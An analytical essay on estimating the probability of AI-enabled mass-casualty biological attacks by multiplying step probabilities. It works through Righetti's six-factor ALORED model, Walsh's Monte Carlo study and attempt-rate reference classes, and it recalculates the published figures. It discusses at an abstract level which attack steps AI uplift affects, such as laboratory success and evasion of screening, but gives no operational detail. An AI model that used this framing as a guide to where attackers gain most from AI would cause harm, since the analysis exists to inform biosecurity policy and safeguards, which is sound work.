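# Estimating the probability of AI-enabled mass-casualty attacks by multiplying steps

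## What it means to multiply the steps of an attack

A mass-casualty attack is one that kills many people. Biological attacks of this kind have been so rare that nobody can estimate their frequency by counting them, and past cases are even less informative about attackers who have help from artificial intelligence (AI). Analysts who still want a numerical estimate usually split the attack into steps that must all succeed, estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities. This is called conjunctive decomposition.

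The method matters for AI policy because AI companies now test their models for biological capabilities, but a test score does not measure the risk of an attack. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti (2025) asks how much more likely a major epidemic would become if an AI system enabled 10% more science graduates to complete a demanding laboratory task. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an attack is one way to estimate this.

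Published models divide an attack into different steps, but six steps cover most of what they include. A threat actor, a person or group that might attempt an attack, must want to carry it out and try. The actor must get access to a capable AI model. The model must provide enough uplift, which is the increase in the actor's chance of success compared with using other available tools. The actor must then obtain materials and get past screening and other detection. Screening is the checks that suppliers, especially suppliers of synthetic DNA, make on orders and customers. Finally, the actor must disseminate the agent so that it causes harm on the scale in question.

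*Anticipating Biological Risk* (Batalis, 2024), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lays out a similar path from idea to release, but warns that attackers can repeat steps, return to earlier ones or take them in a different order. Each factor in the chain therefore has to be the probability that the actor eventually completes a step, however many tries they make. For example, someone with a 10% chance on each of ten independent tries has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

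### The chain rule

The mathematics behind the method is the chain rule of probability. For steps S₁ to Sₙ, with the vertical bar read as "given that":

P(all succeed) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × P(S₃ | S₁ and S₂) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁ and … and Sₙ₋₁)

Every factor after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the probability of a step given that all earlier steps have succeeded. P(S₂ | S₁) is by definition the share of cases with S₁ in which S₂ also happens, so multiplying it by P(S₁) gives the probability of both. Further steps are added in the same way, and the steps don't need to be independent. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note that the product is exact for their own chains for cyber and biological attacks because they define each stage's probability as conditional on the success of all earlier stages. They call such a structure an AND-gate,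 since every part must succeed.

The formula is exact when each probability is conditional on success at the earlier steps, but people may put unconditional figures into it. Suppose an analyst asks experts what share of would-be attackers could obtain the materials. The relevant share is the one among attackers who have already found a model and learned enough from it, and they are probably a more capable group. Multiplying unconditional figures gives only an approximation, and a poor one where success at one step makes success at the next more likely. Anterola and colleagues run into this problem in their cyber chain. They define its factors conditionally but do not adjust them for the attacker's skill, and they acknowledge that the model neglects correlation between stages. In their biological chain they do condition on skill, so a team's general competence affects every factor.

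Treating each step as a yes-or-no outcome also loses information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) conditions each factor only on whether the previous step succeeded or failed. The paper lists this as a limitation because the model does not capture how partial success at one step can reduce the attacker's chance of escaping detection later.

### From one attempt to a yearly risk

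The product is P, the chance that one attempt succeeds. Estimating the yearly risk also requires the attempt rate, N, which is the number of serious attempts a year. N usually replaces the first of the six steps, the probability that a motivated actor exists. The expected number of successful attacks a year is N × P. Anterola and colleagues multiply this by the expected harm of a successful attack to get the expected harm a year.

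NP is an average and can exceed 1, so it is not itself a probability. If attempts arrive independently at a steady average rate, the chance of a year without any success is exp(−NP), and the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−NP)

When NP is small, it almost equals the probability of at least one success. The gap widens as NP grows. An NP of 0.5 means a 39% chance of at least one success, and an NP of 1 means a 63% chance. Insurers use a related model, the compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random and each causes a loss of random size. *Dark Speculation* (2025) applies it to AI risk and calls it simplistic. The assumption of independent arrivals would fail if attackers imitated one another, or if a first attack led governments to tighten controls.

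An invented example shows the whole calculation. None of these values is an estimate of anything.

| Step | What must be true, given the steps above | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated actor | Someone makes a serious attempt | 2 a year | (counted separately) |
| Access | The actor can use a capable model | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Sufficient uplift | With the model's help, the actor becomes competent enough | 0.1 | 0.08 |
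| Materials | The actor obtains what the attack requires | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Evasion | Nobody detects and stops the attempt | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Dissemination | The release causes mass casualties | 0.2 | 0.004 |

Each attempt has a 0.4% chance of success. At two attempts a year, the expected number of successful attacks per year, NP, is 0.008, or one every 125 years on average. The chance of at least one success in a given year, 1 − exp(−0.008), is about 0.8%. Halving any factor halves the result, whether access falls from 0.8 to 0.4, evasion from 0.5 to 0.25, or the attempt rate from two a year to one.

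### Total risk, AI-involved risk and added risk

That 0.8% is the risk of a successful attack in which the attacker used AI. Some of those attackers would have succeeded without it, so AI does not create all of that risk.

Suppose, as one more invented number, that an actor without the model has a 0.03 chance of becoming competent enough, compared with 0.1 with it, and that everything else stays the same. In a world without the model, two attempts a year would then give a baseline risk of 0.3% a year. In the world with the model, the 80% of actors who have access contribute the 0.8% from the table, and the 20% who lack it contribute another 0.06%, so the total risk is 0.86% a year. The AI-involved risk is 0.80%, and the risk that AI adds is the total minus the baseline, or 0.56%. Each of these three figures is a defensible headline estimate from the same assumptions, yet the largest is about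 50% higher than the smallest.

Anterola and colleagues define AI's contribution by this kind of subtraction, measured in expected harm. They also note that AI can raise any of the three terms: the number of attempts, the chance that each attempt succeeds, or the harm per success. My example fixes the number of attempts at two a year, so it would miss any increase in attempts.

An estimate of added harm can still be gross rather than net. The same paper's illustrative figure for AI-enabled cyber harm, USD 67.9 billion a year, includes what attackers gain from AI but sets defenders' gains to zero. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the harm from common attacks such as phishing, the figure would fall to about USD 30.7 billion.

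Righetti's report gives the baseline and the total separately. Its six-factor model (ALORED) puts the current yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf, meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, at 0.15%. If future AI systems crossed certain capability thresholds and nobody added safeguards, the probability would be 1.0%. That second figure is the total for this kind of attack, so AI's contribution is the difference, about 0.85 percentage points.

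Some modellers make the comparison at every step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) includes a prompt that gives the estimator an actor's baseline success rate at a step and a task that the AI model can solve consistently, and asks for a new success rate with a minimum and a maximum. If the task is a poor match for the step, the estimator is told to be less certain, but not necessarily to lower the estimate. This method works only where a baseline exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports difficulty with attacks that nobody would attempt without AI, because the baseline numbers of actors and attempts are zero and multiplying them gives no useful answer.

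### How many deaths count

There is no agreed number of deaths that makes an attack a mass-casualty attack, and the choice changes the estimate. California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most advanced AI models, uses a low threshold. It was signed on September 29, 2025 (*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), the law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage to property. The committee's synopsis shortens this to "more than 50 deaths", which leaves out serious injuries. The definition also excludes risks from information that people can find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, so it is closer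 to added risk than to AI-involved risk.

Righetti counts only epidemics in which a pathogen that spreads from person to person causes more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years. The 2009 swine flu meets that size threshold, but the anthrax letters of 2001 do not. An attack that killed 500 people would count under SB 53 but not in the GovAI figures. A survey about attacks with over a million deaths would cover even rarer events.

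The casualty threshold is usually part of the definition of the last factor. Suppose the 0.2 for dissemination in the invented example is the chance of more than 50 deaths, and that one in ten of those attacks would kill more than 10,000. For the higher threshold, the factor becomes 0.02 and the yearly risk 0.08%. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore publish figures ten times apart because they used different thresholds.

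Using expected deaths avoids the cut-off, but the result is easy to misread. Righetti's scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, an average over many years with no such epidemic and a rare year with one, for which the report's central estimate is 2.5 million deaths. Anterola and colleagues face a similar problem when they compare their yearly cyber total with SB 53's $1 billion. The law's figure applies to a single incident, while most of their total comes from many small ones, so they compare the two only by order of magnitude.

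### Where the method comes from

Engineers developed quantitative risk assessment for technical systems. Righetti traces how analysts applied it to bombs on passenger aircraft, improvised explosives, nuclear terrorism and research that makes pathogens more dangerous. This use was contested from the start. Unlike the parts of a machine, terrorists may change their plans when a weakness is fixed. There are also few past attacks to check estimates against, and Matthew Bunn and John Mueller reached vastly different conclusions using similar models of nuclear terrorism. The literature that Righetti reviews recommends simple models, a representative range of expert opinion, and a discussion in words alongside the numbers.

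Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson published a risk-chain model for biological threats in 2020. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) drew on this model to compare attacks with and without AI. It pairs each scenario with a version in which the actor also uses AI. Both versions have the same five steps (ideation, acquisition, production, weaponisation and delivery), because Walsh judged that the AI tools of 2024 could not reliably replace any of them. AI raises the risk if it increases either the probability or the consequences of an attack, and the other does not fall enough to offset the increase.

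Walsh took the numbers from an OpenAI experiment that set 100 people five written tasks, roughly one for each step. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use a chatbot. Biosecurity experts marked the accuracy of their answers from 0 to 10, and Walsh used these marks as a proxy for probabilities of success in a Monte Carlo simulation. Each of its 10,000 runs drew a random value for every step and multiplied the five. The average product was 0.005 without the chatbot and 0.017 with it. If a successful attack is assumed to kill 100,000 people, those averages correspond to 500 and 1,700 expected deaths.

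The threefold difference is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between its two groups. A gap of 25 to 30% at each of the five steps is enough to produce a threefold difference when multiplied, so if the small gaps are noise, the large one is too. The scores also aren't conditional probabilities, because OpenAI gave everyone all five tasks regardless of how they did on the earlier ones. And the scores measure written plans, which Walsh distinguishes from the ability to carry them out.

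Walsh presents the result as a theoretical exercise and doubts that a framework with so many assumptions will have broad quantitative use. The paper also rates an unskilled actor's chance of success as high at ideation, medium at delivery, and low at acquisition, production and weaponisation. These ratings rest only on the author's judgement. If they are right, an AI system that helped with the three hardest steps would matter more than one that supplied ideas.

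## A six-factor model of bioterrorism, worked through

Walsh had only test scores to multiply. Righetti's GovAI report gives a reasoned estimate and a range for every factor, which makes it the fullest published example of the method. It also prints its inputs, so readers can redo the multiplication. Doing so reveals some inconsistencies between the tables and shows that most of the estimated risk today comes from a small group of experts, while most of the risk in the AI scenarios comes from non-experts.

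### What the model covers

Righetti models one scenario, in which a lone wolf makes a known virus that spreads between people, releases it on purpose and causes an epidemic that exceeds the report's threshold of 10,000 deaths. The lone wolf can be a group of up to five people, and can share a terrorist organisation's ideology but can't take its orders. Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", fits this definition, but Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, does not, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons.

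Righetti chose a virus that spreads because it could kill so many people. Raising the yearly chance of an outbreak that kills 300,000 people by 0.5 percentage points adds 1,500 expected deaths a year. Agents that don't spread would be unlikely to cause that many. Terrorist attacks with biological agents killed nine people between 1970 and 2019, and for agents that don't spread to kill more than 1,000 people a year, there would have to be more than ten attacks annually that each killed over 100. The main exception is a weapon produced on an industrial scale, which Righetti considers plausible only for groups with more money.

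The model covers lone wolves because AI could change their chances the most. They are among the actors least able to succeed today, whereas a moderately funded group may already have a fair chance without AI. This focus is sensible for studying uplift, but it leaves out many of the most capable attackers, as well as states and laboratory accidents. Righetti therefore suggests treating the results as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI systems with the capabilities in question.

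### The six factors

The name ALORED comes from the initials of the factors:

- A, actors: the number of people in the world who have a given level of education and could pay for the equipment, which Righetti prices at $10,000 to $100,000.
- L, laboratory success: the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory, with nobody trying to stop them.
- O, operational success: the share of those people who would also succeed in the real world, where they must obtain materials, set up a laboratory, avoid detection and release the virus.
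- R, radicalisation: the share of capable people who, in a given year, put at least one month of effort into making a virus as a weapon.
- E, escalation: the probability that a release causes more than 10,000 deaths.
- D, deaths: the number of people such an epidemic kills.

The product A × L × O is the number of people who could carry out the attack. Multiplying that by R and E gives the expected number of epidemics a year, and multiplying that number by D gives expected deaths a year.

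These factors don't exactly match the six steps in the previous section. Materials, evasion and most of dissemination fall under O. Access to a model has no factor of its own, so AI affects the result only by changing the values of the other factors. R comes fourth, although an attacker must want to attack before doing anything else. The order doesn't change the product, but it makes R conditional on being capable of the attack.

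Righetti runs the chain separately for three groups and adds the results. The groups are people with PhDs in laboratory ("wet-lab") biology, people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and everyone else who could afford an attempt. A single average would hide that the largest group is also the least skilled.

The number of actors is one of the better-supported inputs. For the PhDs, Righetti starts from about 2,600 relevant doctorates a year in the United States. He counts 16 years' worth of graduates, not the full 45 years of the working-age population, because earlier classes were smaller and some of their skills may be out of date. He then assumes that 60% could afford the equipment and multiplies by 3.5 to cover the rest of the world. That gives roughly 100,000 people, which he raises to 150,000 after comparing it with private sources. Similar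 reasoning gives 20 million STEM graduates and 200 million others.

As far as anyone knows, no one has caused an epidemic of this size on purpose, so Righetti estimates D from natural pandemics. Most of the sources he compares imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths. Much of that average comes from a small chance of a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people. Without those extreme cases, the average drops to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. He settles on 2.5 million, with a 90% credible interval of 0.1 to 10 million.

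L depends on how long people keep trying. Righetti estimates that about half of the remaining attackers give up with each doubling of the time spent. Of those who put in one month, 32% would still be working after three months, 16% after six and 8% after a year. L is the average of the success rates at different durations, weighted by how many people last that long.

Righetti rates the available evidence as high for A and D, medium for O, and low for L, R and E. The three factors with the weakest evidence are in the middle of the chain, where AI would have its effect.

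### The baseline by hand

The report gives inconsistent values for some inputs. For the two groups without PhDs, operational success is 33% in the summary table and 26% in the later ones, but the final figure in the text is 50%. Laboratory success for "others" is 0.1% in some tables and 0.05% in another. The summary table also labels its operational row as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", although the model uses those numbers as the percentage who get through. A later table correctly labels almost the same figures as success rates.

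The calculation below uses the summary table's values and treats the operational row as the share who succeed. It is independent of Righetti's simulation.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| L: laboratory success | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| O: operational success | 67% | 33% | 33% |
| Capable people (A × L × O) | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 |
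| R: attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Expected releases a year | 0.0060 | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| E: escalation | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% |

The three chances add up to about 0.17% a year, or one epidemic in a little under 600 years. Righetti's Monte Carlo simulation of 100,000 runs gives a similar central estimate of 0.15%, but its 90% credible interval runs from 0.02% to 1.4%, a 70-fold range.

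PhDs account for about 70% of the total, although they are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model. They are 20 times as likely as STEM graduates to succeed in the laboratory, twice as likely to succeed operationally, and, in Righetti's judgement, ten times as likely to try. Multiplied together, these differences make one PhD about as dangerous as 400 STEM graduates, and the model has only 133 of those graduates for each PhD.

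The inconsistent inputs barely affect this baseline. With 26% operational success for both groups without PhDs, the total is 0.16%, and with 50% it is 0.20%. The mistaken label is harder to notice, because someone who took it literally, giving PhDs a 33% chance of getting through and the others 67%, would still get a total of 0.17%. But the PhDs' share would fall from 70% to 36%, so a plausible total is a weak check on whether the parts are right.

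If R applied to everyone in each group, not only to the capable people, the same numbers would give about 2.6 serious attempts a year worldwide: 2.0 by "others", 0.6 by STEM graduates and 0.05 by PhDs. Only about one in 300 would involve someone able to make and release a virus, and only one in five of those releases would start an epidemic. In the notation of the previous section, N is 2.6 and P is about 0.07%. The yearly risk can therefore be low even with two or three attempts a year, if nearly all of them fail. The number of attempts would be lower if capable people were more willing to try than the rest of their group.

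### Scenario A: help in the laboratory and with operations

Righetti then asks what would happen if future AI systems crossed two thresholds. Both scenarios are hypothetical and assume no new safeguards, to help decision-makers judge how much safeguards would be worth.

The first threshold, "AI Lab Coach", is met if, in a randomised trial, AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can complete a demanding virology task within three months by 10 percentage points, for example from 1% to 11%. Righetti specifies 100 participants, all with internet access. One group would also have AI systems roughly as good as those of 2023, and the other would have the best current models, without refusals. The second threshold, "AI Ops Coach", is met if STEM graduates using AI produce attack plans that receive an average score of 7 out of 9 from a panel of judges appointed by the US national security community.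 In an earlier RAND study, teams with only the internet scored 3.5.

A trial of that size might not settle whether a model had crossed the first threshold. If the groups were equal in size, one would expect about half a success without the better AI and five or six with it. A result of one success against six would match the threshold exactly but would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Righetti asks readers to assume that a second team replicates the findings, which would help.

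Righetti changes five numbers to turn the thresholds into risk. Laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% for STEM graduates, from 0.1% to 1% for others and from 20% to 40% for PhDs. The radicalisation rate doubles for STEM graduates and for others, because Righetti reasons that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. Operational success stays the same, even though the second threshold is about operations. Righetti assumes that AI's help with planning would be roughly offset by the less talented people it brings through the laboratory stage, who would be worse at every later step without its help.

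In the simulation, the number of capable people rises from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, with an interval of 0.15% to 12.75%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti uses a figure from US government guidance of about $8.75 million per life, which makes the 12,000 added deaths equivalent to about $100 billion a year. The web summary of Righetti's report still shows older results, in which the yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

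The hand calculation shows where the increase comes from:

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable people, baseline | 20,100 | 66,000 | 66,000 | 152,100 |
| Capable people, Scenario A | 40,200 | 726,000 | 660,000 | 1,426,200 |
| Yearly chance, baseline | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.17% |
| Yearly chance, Scenario A | 0.24% | 0.87% | 0.26% | 1.38% |

STEM graduates now account for 63% of the risk, up from 23%. The PhDs' share falls from 70% to 18%, even though the risk they contribute doubles, because the risk from graduates grows 22-fold. The simulated number of capable people rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people belong to groups in which attempts are rarer.

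The gap between the total calculated by hand (1.38%) and Righetti's simulated figure (1.05%) is wider than it was in the baseline. The disputed value for operational success now matters more because people without PhDs account for most of the risk. Using 26% for that value gives a total of 1.14%, much closer to the simulated figure, while the 50% given in the text gives almost 2%, so the simulation probably used 26%.

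Making the changes one at a time separates what a trial could measure from what Righetti infers. Raising laboratory success for STEM graduates alone increases the yearly chance from 0.17% to 0.57%. Extending the help to others brings it to 0.69%, and including PhDs brings it to 0.81%. Doubling the radicalisation rates then brings it to 1.38%. The trial would provide direct evidence only about the first change, which accounts for about a third of the total increase. The largest increase comes from doubling the radicalisation rates, an assumption about motivation that no laboratory trial could test. The size of that increase depends on the order of the changes, and doubling the rates first would add only about 0.05 percentage points.

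Even the first change, which carries the trial's 11% straight into the model, probably overstates the effect, unless attackers who keep going for longer do far better than 11%. Participants in the trial would have money, a laboratory, three months and a financial reward for success. Righetti estimates that two-thirds of real attackers who put in a month would give up before the third month.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison. It surveyed 46 subject-matter experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions). On the closest matching questions, their median estimate of the yearly risk was about 0.3% today and about 2% with AI of this kind. Those figures are higher than the model's, possibly because they include laboratory accidents, but the proportional increase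 is similar. The respondents had not seen Righetti's estimates, so the agreement is somewhat reassuring. But the two sets of estimates are not fully independent, because Righetti used other answers from the same survey when choosing the model's inputs.

### Scenario B: adding virus discovery

Scenario B keeps everything in Scenario A and adds a third threshold. It is met when a team of experts working with AI or other new tools designs a virus that most members of an officially appointed panel judge likely to cause an outbreak comparable to COVID-19. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, since the new knowledge doesn't make anyone better at laboratory work. Righetti instead raises the chance of escalation after a release from 20% to 30%, and the deaths per epidemic from 2.5 million to 10 million.

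The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, with an interval of 0.17% to 14.6%. Expected deaths rise much more, from 14,000 to 52,000 a year, with an interval of 4,000 to 985,000. Scenario A mostly makes epidemics more frequent, while virus discovery mostly makes them deadlier. A policy threshold based on the probability of an attack would therefore hardly distinguish the two scenarios, but one based on expected deaths would, because they differ by almost a factor of four.

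### Why the printed numbers do not multiply

Some of these results look wrong at first. Multiplying a 0.15% yearly chance by 2.5 million deaths gives 3,750, not 2,000. In Scenario B, raising escalation from 20% to 30% should raise the chance of an epidemic by half, but that chance rises by only about a quarter.

The difference probably arises because the simulation draws from the ranges, whose midpoints differ from the central values in the tables. Righetti mostly uses lognormal distributions, for which the midpoint of a range is the square root of the product of its two ends. For a range of 0.1 to 10 million deaths, that is 1 million. The table's figure of 2.5 million is close to the distribution's mean, which a few enormous epidemics raise. In Scenario B, the range for escalation is 10% to 60%, so its midpoint is about 24% rather than the table's 30%. Using these midpoints gives 1,500 deaths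 a year for the baseline and an increase of about a fifth for Scenario B, both much closer to the simulated results.

Each run of the simulation produces its own expected number of deaths a year, and the headline figures of 2,000 and 14,000 are the medians of those results. A single expected value that took all of Righetti's uncertainty into account would be the mean, which is higher because some runs came out very much higher than the median. If the results are roughly lognormal, their published ranges imply a mean about four times the median, or around 8,000 deaths a year in the baseline and more than 50,000 in Scenario A. The same reasoning would raise the baseline chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to about 0.35%. These conversions are rough, and the means depend heavily on how far the upper tails extend, which is also where the evidence is weakest.

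## The first step: someone who wants to attack and tries

To estimate the attempt rate, a modeller multiplies the number of people who might attack by the share of them who try each year. Education statistics give a reasonable figure for the number of people. The share who try is much harder to estimate because there are almost no past attempts to count.

Righetti sets the bar for an attempt at a month of effort because the laboratory work alone would take that long. This leaves out people who tell a pollster that a pandemic would be a good thing, and even people who would press a button to start one but wouldn't work for it. His rates for the three groups in the model are as follows, with the attempts they would imply if they applied to everyone in each group:

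| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Attempts per million people a year | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 90% credible interval | 0.03 to 3 | 0.003 to 0.3 | 0.003 to 0.3 |
| Implied attempts a year | 0.045 | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The total is about 2.6 attempts a year, but it would be 0.7 if all three rates were at the bottom of their ranges and 66 if all were at the top. The range for "others" may contain an error, because it is identical to the range for STEM graduates and the central value of 0.01 is close to the bottom of it. Righetti's model applies the rates only to people who could succeed, which gives a chance of about 1% a year that one of them makes an attempt, with an interval of 0.1% to 8%.

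### Where the rates come from

Because there are so few direct cases, Righetti used reference classes, which are better-recorded events that resemble the one in question. For each class, he divided the number of events by the number of people who could have committed them and by the number of years covered. The table converts the main results in his appendix to a common unit.

| Reference class | Events | Rate per million people a year |
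|---|---|---|
| People with a STEM education who pursued biological agents, 1993–2024 | about 6.5 | 0.01 |
| Cases that might have turned to epidemic agents, 1970–2024 | about 2.5 | 0.002 |
| Plots to assassinate a US president since the Second World War | 32 | 0.002 |
| Public mass shootings in the United States, 1976–2018 | 158 | 0.015 |
| Murder-suicides by airline pilots, 1970–2024 | 6 | 0.3 |

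Applying each figure to epidemics requires judgement. Righetti thinks epidemic terrorism is probably more than ten times rarer than mass shootings or pilot suicides, but he also suspects that the databases miss many attempts. He settles on presidential assassination plots as roughly the right comparison.

The main text of his report gives the rate of those plots as about 0.1 per million people a year, calculated from "32 per 400M people-years". The appendix gives one per 400 million person-years, which is about 40 times lower. The appendix is right, because 32 plots among an average of 175 million adults over nearly 80 years is one for every 430 million person-years.

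This error may have affected the model's rate for STEM graduates. That rate, 0.03 per million per year, is the geometric midpoint of 0.01 (from the cases involving biological agents) and 0.1 (from the assassination plots). Righetti doesn't say that he calculated it this way, but if he did, correcting the assassination rate would lower it to about 0.005. In his appendix, he reaches an even lower rate. He concludes that a given person has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a serious attempt in a year, or 0.001 per million, with a range of 0.0002 to 0.02. The model's central value is above the top of that range. For 20 million STEM graduates, the appendix rate means one attempt every 50 years (Righetti writes 25), and the model's rate means one every 20 months.

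The estimate of 0.03 per million also looks too high when compared with mass shootings. It implies that STEM graduates would try to start epidemics twice as often as American adults commit public mass shootings, although Righetti expects epidemic terrorism to be much rarer. He could defend 0.03 as an allowance for unrecorded attempts, but the estimate would then depend mainly on the size of that allowance and little on the reference classes.

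The cases in the second row of the table are also a mismatch, because they are organisations rather than lone wolves. They come from a database compiled by Rose Hadshar. Its one strong case is Aum Shinrikyo, and the weaker ones include al-Qaeda and Islamic State.

Righetti also estimates the rate from the number of people whose beliefs might lead them to attack. He estimates that 0.05 to 0.5% of US adults hold views that, in extreme form, could justify causing an epidemic, such as apocalyptic religion, hatred of humanity or radical environmentalism. He assumes that 2 to 8% of them support the extreme form, that between one in 6,000 and one in 600,000 of those supporters act violently in a given year, and that 10 to 50% of such acts would be attempts to cause a pandemic. The median result is one attempt in the United States every ten years, or 0.0005 per million people a year. The 90% range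 runs from 1.7 attempts a year to one in about 180 years.

This estimate uses conjunctive decomposition again, this time for a single factor in a larger chain. The first input rests largely on the relative sizes of online forums, and Righetti warns that many of their members may be trolling. He treats the result as a lower bound because some attackers have no worked-out ideology.

The survey by Williams and colleagues produced much higher numbers. Respondents' answers implied that about one expert in 100,000 would make a serious attempt in 2026, which would mean 1.5 attempts a year by biology PhDs alone. Two respondents' answers implied one in 1,000, or 150 attempts a year. Righetti considers such figures absurd and uses the survey only as an upper bound.

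None of the reference classes directly supports the PhD rate. Righetti sets it at ten times the rate for STEM graduates because the survey respondents also expected experts to try more often, and because people who know the field are more aware of the option and more likely to succeed. His example is Bruce Ivins, the anthrax researcher whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 letter attacks. One suspected case shows that such a person may exist, but it isn't enough to establish a tenfold difference.

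### Attempts that never reach the records

People who give up or get caught early may never enter a database, which is a weakness of all the reference classes. According to an FBI assessment that Righetti cites, US state and local authorities don't have to report ideologically motivated crimes they handle themselves.

He illustrates the gap with ricin, a poison from castor beans. The United States has had about eight public incidents this century, or 0.3 a year, but some of the experts he interviewed felt strongly that the true number is above ten a year. Even the public count looks low, because CNN's *Ricin Fast Facts* (2026), a selective timeline, lists six separate US cases between October 2003 and April 2013 alone.

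Several of those cases came to light late or by chance. Police found ricin in a Las Vegas hotel room in 2008 after the occupant went to hospital with breathing problems. An Ohio man's ricin turned up in 2011 in a coffee can in his foreclosed home, about ten years after he made it. Officials intercepted a ricin letter to the White House in November 2003, but the public didn't hear of it until the following February.

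This evidence does not justify multiplying the attempt rate for viruses by 30. The ten-a-year figure is a guess, and many of the suspected ricin cases may have involved much less than a month of effort. Also, an epidemic that killed 10,000 people would be noticed, although people might mistake it for a natural outbreak. If there were 30 times as many attempts as the records show, nearly all the extra ones must therefore have failed. Evidence of under-reporting should raise the estimated number of attempts and lower the estimated chance that each one succeeds. Correcting only the number of attempts would raise the estimated risk thirtyfold without any new evidence that attacks work.

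### Rates that move

Even a complete record would only describe the past, and motives for terrorism rise and fall. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than five a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, and people without any link to a group carried out about half of them. There is some evidence that media coverage of suicides and public shootings leads to imitation, but COVID-19 does not seem to have made al-Qaeda or Islamic State more interested in biological weapons. An average over 30 years could easily be wrong by a factor of three in a particular year.

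The rate of attempts may also depend on the odds of success. Righetti compares someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success with someone who expects three months and a 20% chance. The first would need 100 years of effort for each expected success and the second 15 months, an 80-fold difference. That difference would probably affect who tries, so Righetti's AI scenarios double the rate for people without PhDs.

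Unlike machine parts, attackers respond to incentives. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, the National Academies' review of the US government's 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, concluded that probability trees alone are not enough to model terrorism.

### Most attackers give up

The attempt rate counts everyone who keeps trying for at least a month. Righetti's assumption about how quickly attackers give up implies that 1/*t* of them are still trying after *t* months, or 8% after a year. If there are 2.6 attempts a year, fewer than one of them would last three months, and one every five years would last a full year.

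The evidence for this curve is indirect. Hadshar used public reports of bomb plots and biological cases to estimate how long past attackers had planned. Depending on the set of cases, 46 to 58% had kept going for three months and 5 to 45% for a year. These figures probably exaggerate persistence, since a plot dropped after five weeks rarely leaves a record. The survey respondents gave lower estimates of about 35% at three months and 5% at a year. Righetti also looked at diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions, only as a sanity check. His own range for the share still trying after a year is 2 to 30%.

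Most of the chance of success in the laboratory comes from the few people who persist. The median survey respondent gave a STEM graduate a 0.8% chance of success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. When Righetti combined these chances with the share of people who last that long, those who work for at least a year accounted for 63% of the group's total chance of success. The number of attempts is therefore a poor measure of risk unless the modeller also knows how long they last.

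AI could raise the risk at this step by helping people succeed within the first three to six months, before most of them stop, or by keeping discouraged people going. Righetti mentions the second possibility but leaves it out of his scenarios. He also assumes that PhDs and novices give up at the same rate, although someone who expects to succeed might well try for longer.

Someone who gives up on a virus may still attack by other means. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, turned to sarin after several failures with biological agents. Such an attacker drops out of the epidemic model but still belongs in a broader estimate of mass-casualty attacks.

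### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

Righetti's groups differ in skill, but all consist of individuals or very small teams. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) compares a wider range of actors, from biohackers to governments, by how likely each is to be the source of a biological attack. Strong actors are far more likely to succeed, but there are far fewer of them.

Their chain runs from intent to a biological event through independent steps. They assume that the number of actors falls steeply as power increases, following a power law. An actor's chance of passing each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest to close to one for the strongest.

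To see how these assumptions interact, suppose that 10,000 amateurs each have a 20% chance of passing any given step, ten powerful actors each have a 90% chance, and all of them try.

| Steps | Expected successes, amateurs | Expected successes, powerful actors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 80 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 4.3 |

With eight steps, almost all the danger comes from the ten powerful actors. With three, the amateurs as a group are about eleven times as dangerous as the powerful actors, even though none of the amateurs has become more skilled. The paper's result is that a powerful actor would probably be behind any attack that occurred, but weaker actors quickly become the main danger as the number of steps falls. When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one does most to limit who succeeds.

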